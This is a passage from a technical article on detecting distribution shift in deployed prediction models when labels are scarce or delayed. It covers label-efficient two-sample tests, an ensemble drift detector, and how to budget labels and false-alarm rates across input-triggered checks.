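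Later papers confirm that the method depends on good uncertainty scores. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that poor scores can produce very noisy estimates and wide confidence intervals. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, call the original approach brittle when scores are noisy, and learn from data how much to rely on them. Wu (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, updates both the predictions and the choice of which cases to label as labels arrive. On eight datasets, this method was nearly always more efficient than an earlier sequential version, but comparisons with uniform sampling and ordinary prediction-powered inference showed that the extra adaptivity sometimes hurts.

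In these examples, targeting saves a few labels a day, but targeting the wrong cases can delay detection by weeks. An operator who wants to detect shifts of any kind should therefore choose a large share of the sample at random.

### Label-efficient two-sample tests

Li, Dasarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A label-efficient two-sample test*, choose labels to compare whole distributions, but they use "label" differently, to mean which of two groups a case belongs to. In their example, researchers can cheaply measure thousands of people's gait, speech and typing speed with smartphones, but they need an expensive brain scan to find out whether a person has a build-up of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. The test is designed to detect whether the phone measurements differ between people with and without the build-up, using as few scans as possible.

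It has three stages:

1. Buy group tags for a small random sample, and train a classifier to estimate the probability that a case belongs to each group.
2. Spend half the remaining budget on the cases most likely to belong to one group, and half on those most likely to belong to the other. The researchers call this the bimodal query.
3. Run a two-sample test on all the tagged cases. The default is the Friedman–Rafsky test, which connects the cases in the shortest possible network and counts the links between different groups. Few such links mean that the groups are separate.

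The bimodal query picks the cases where the groups differ most, which makes a real difference easier to detect. If the groups have the same distribution, the measurements don't help predict a person's group, so picking extreme cases shouldn't create a difference. Li and colleagues therefore argue that a permutation test keeps its false-alarm rate. The argument is clearest if the final test leaves out the first-stage cases, because their tags influence which cases the second stage picks. Li and colleagues include those cases, but the false-alarm rate in their simulations was still consistent with the intended 5%.

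The experiments compared the bimodal query with random sampling, with picking the most uncertain cases, and with picking the most certain cases regardless of group. The data were simulated points, images of digits, and cognitive test scores from 1,000 people in an Alzheimer's study, 750 with high amyloid and 250 with low. In the digit experiment, one group contained a single digit and the other had 30% of its images replaced with another digit. The bimodal query missed fewer differences than the alternatives when the budget covered only a small share of the tags. In another simulation, the number of coordinates rose from 2 to 18 while only one differed between the groups. As coordinates were added, misses rose steeply with random sampling but hardly changed with the bimodal query.

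Li, Berisha and Dasarathy (2025), in *Advanced Tutorial*, describe an anytime-valid version, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each tag, it computes the product of

share of this tag so far / probability the classifier gave this tag

over all the cases tagged since testing began, and declares a difference when the product falls to 5%. Suppose the classifier gives each correct tag a probability of 90%. After six correct predictions, three for each group, the product is (0.5/0.9)⁶, or about 3%, so the test can stop. If the classifier can't predict the tags, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever falling that low.

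The tutorial also compares the minimum power that each method guarantees. Targeting guarantees more power only if the extra information from the chosen cases outweighs the classifier's errors. A bad classifier can therefore waste the labeling budget, but it doesn't cause false alarms.

These tests don't carry over directly to a deployed model, where the two groups are the reference period and the later period. The operator knows each case's group from its date but doesn't know its outcome Y. Replacing the group tag with Y would test whether inputs are related to outcomes, not whether that relation has changed.

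An operator could still label the most revealing inputs, but would need a test that this selection doesn't bias. If a lender labels mainly self-employed applicants in the new period, a test of the joint distribution of X and Y will detect the lender's own selection. Choosing cases by X alone leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, so a test of P(Y | X) avoids this problem.

Weighting the cases could also work. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends active inference to averages over pairs or larger groups of cases, which are used to compute the MMD² estimate in a kernel test. But this estimate doesn't follow a normal distribution when nothing has changed, so a targeted kernel test would need its own way of setting the threshold.

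### Combining early warnings with late labels

The ensemble that Xu and Klabjan tested on delayed labels uses both inputs and late labels. It combines six signals:

- the model's smoothed error rate on cases whose labels have arrived
- the size of the gradient for those cases, meaning how strongly they would change the model in training
- the model's uncertainty, measured by how much its highest and second-highest class probabilities overlap
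- the Hellinger distance, which measures how far the distribution of each feature has moved
- the error of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild inputs, which does worse on unfamiliar ones
- how improbable the new inputs are under a model of the training inputs

Only the error rate and the gradient need labels. For each signal, the system tracks the running average p and its standard deviation s, and counts a vote for drift when

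p + s > p_min + 3 · s_min

where p_min and s_min are the values from the time when p + s was lowest. A vote from the error rate is enough to raise an alarm. Otherwise, at least three of the other five signals must agree, so the four input signals can raise one before any labels arrive. A lower threshold, with 2 in place of 3, marks the start of a warning period, and the system retrains the model on data from those periods.

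In the stream of digit images with nine sudden changes and random label delays, the ensemble found eight changes and raised ten alarms. ADWIN found seven but raised 19 alarms, and DDM found only two. In Xu and Klabjan's figures, the ensemble took 26.3 batches on average to detect a change, which is slower than ADWIN (23.4) and DDM (25.5), although they describe it as the fastest. These averages leave out missed changes, so a method that finds only the easiest ones can look fast.

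Even with the early signals, label delay still slowed detection. When a fixed delay rose from two batches to ten, the ensemble's detection time rose from 25.1 to 34.1 batches in this stream and from 20.9 to 29.7 in the stream with gradual changes. Both increases are close to the eight batches of extra delay.

Another experiment removed one signal at a time. Removing the error rate lowered the model's accuracy over three image streams by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.4 points for removing any other single signal. The input signals were still useful together, since average accuracy was 97.6% with all six signals and 94.1% with only the error rate. Every change in these streams brought in digits from a different collection, so the inputs always changed too. The voting rule also has no stated false-alarm rate, so an operator can't tell in advance how many false alarms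 to expect.

### Saving labels for a warning

In a two-stage scheme, the operator treats an alarm about the inputs as a reason to collect labels and check whether the model has got worse, not as evidence that it has.

Suppose the operator in the running example can buy labels without delay, for example by paying someone to read scans the same day. The operator uses 10 of the 20 labels in the daily budget on a random sample and saves the other 10. After 30 days without a warning, the operator has saved 300 labels. If an input test then raises a warning, the operator can label 300 random cases from the next day's 1,000. This gives about 81% power to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, so the operator can find out within a day instead of waiting 13 days.

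A pure concept shift gives no warning because the inputs stay the same. The random sample still detects it, but at 10 labels a day it takes 26 days instead of 13 to collect 253 labels. By then the model has made about 1,300 extra mistakes instead of 650. Without the random sample, the operator would detect this shift only by luck.

The scheme therefore helps only if enough harmful changes also alter the inputs. If every warning comes on the first day and the check takes one more day, the average wait falls below 13 days only when at least 54% of harmful changes trigger a warning. Operators rarely know this share in advance, but past failures may help them estimate it roughly.

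Harmless warnings use up the reserve. The earlier example of weekly input tests produced about 13 warnings a year, only about two of them for harmful changes. Checking each with 300 labels would take 3,900 labels, slightly more than the 3,650 the operator sets aside in a year. If two warnings came in the same week, checking the first would leave no labels for the second. An anytime-valid test could stop early when a failure is severe, leaving some labels in reserve.

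A reserve can't speed up an outcome that hasn't happened yet. If labels take 60 days, checking a warning takes about 62 days instead of 73, and finding a pure concept shift takes about 86.

### Sharing the false-alarm rate

In this scheme, a warning from the input test only prompts the operator to label some cases. False alarms matter mainly in the label test, where they could lead the operator to withdraw or retrain a model that still works. The input test can therefore be quite sensitive, as long as the labeling budget is large enough to check its warnings.

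The label test should use only cases from after the warning. If a day happens to include many difficult cases, and the resulting drop in confidence triggers a warning, that day will probably also have an unusually high error rate. Testing the same cases would therefore raise too many false alarms. Later cases shouldn't be unusually difficult unless the inputs really have changed.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. If 11 of the 13 warnings in a year are harmless and each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 43%. An operator who wants to keep the yearly chance at 5% could split that 5% evenly between the random sample and the checks. The label budget allows about 12 checks a year at 300 labels each, so each check gets a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. At that rate, the power of 300 labels falls from 81% to about 40%, and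 reaching 80% would take about 540 labels, or 54 days of saved labels.

Halving the false-alarm rate for the random sample matters less. A single test at 2.5% needs about 316 labels, which takes 32 days instead of 26. Checking this sample continually would take longer, as with any anytime-valid test. The operator could also divide the 5% unequally, giving more to the random sample if pure concept shift is the main worry.

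An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms could instead keep a 5% false-alarm rate for each check. The harmless warnings would then cause a false alarm about once every two years.
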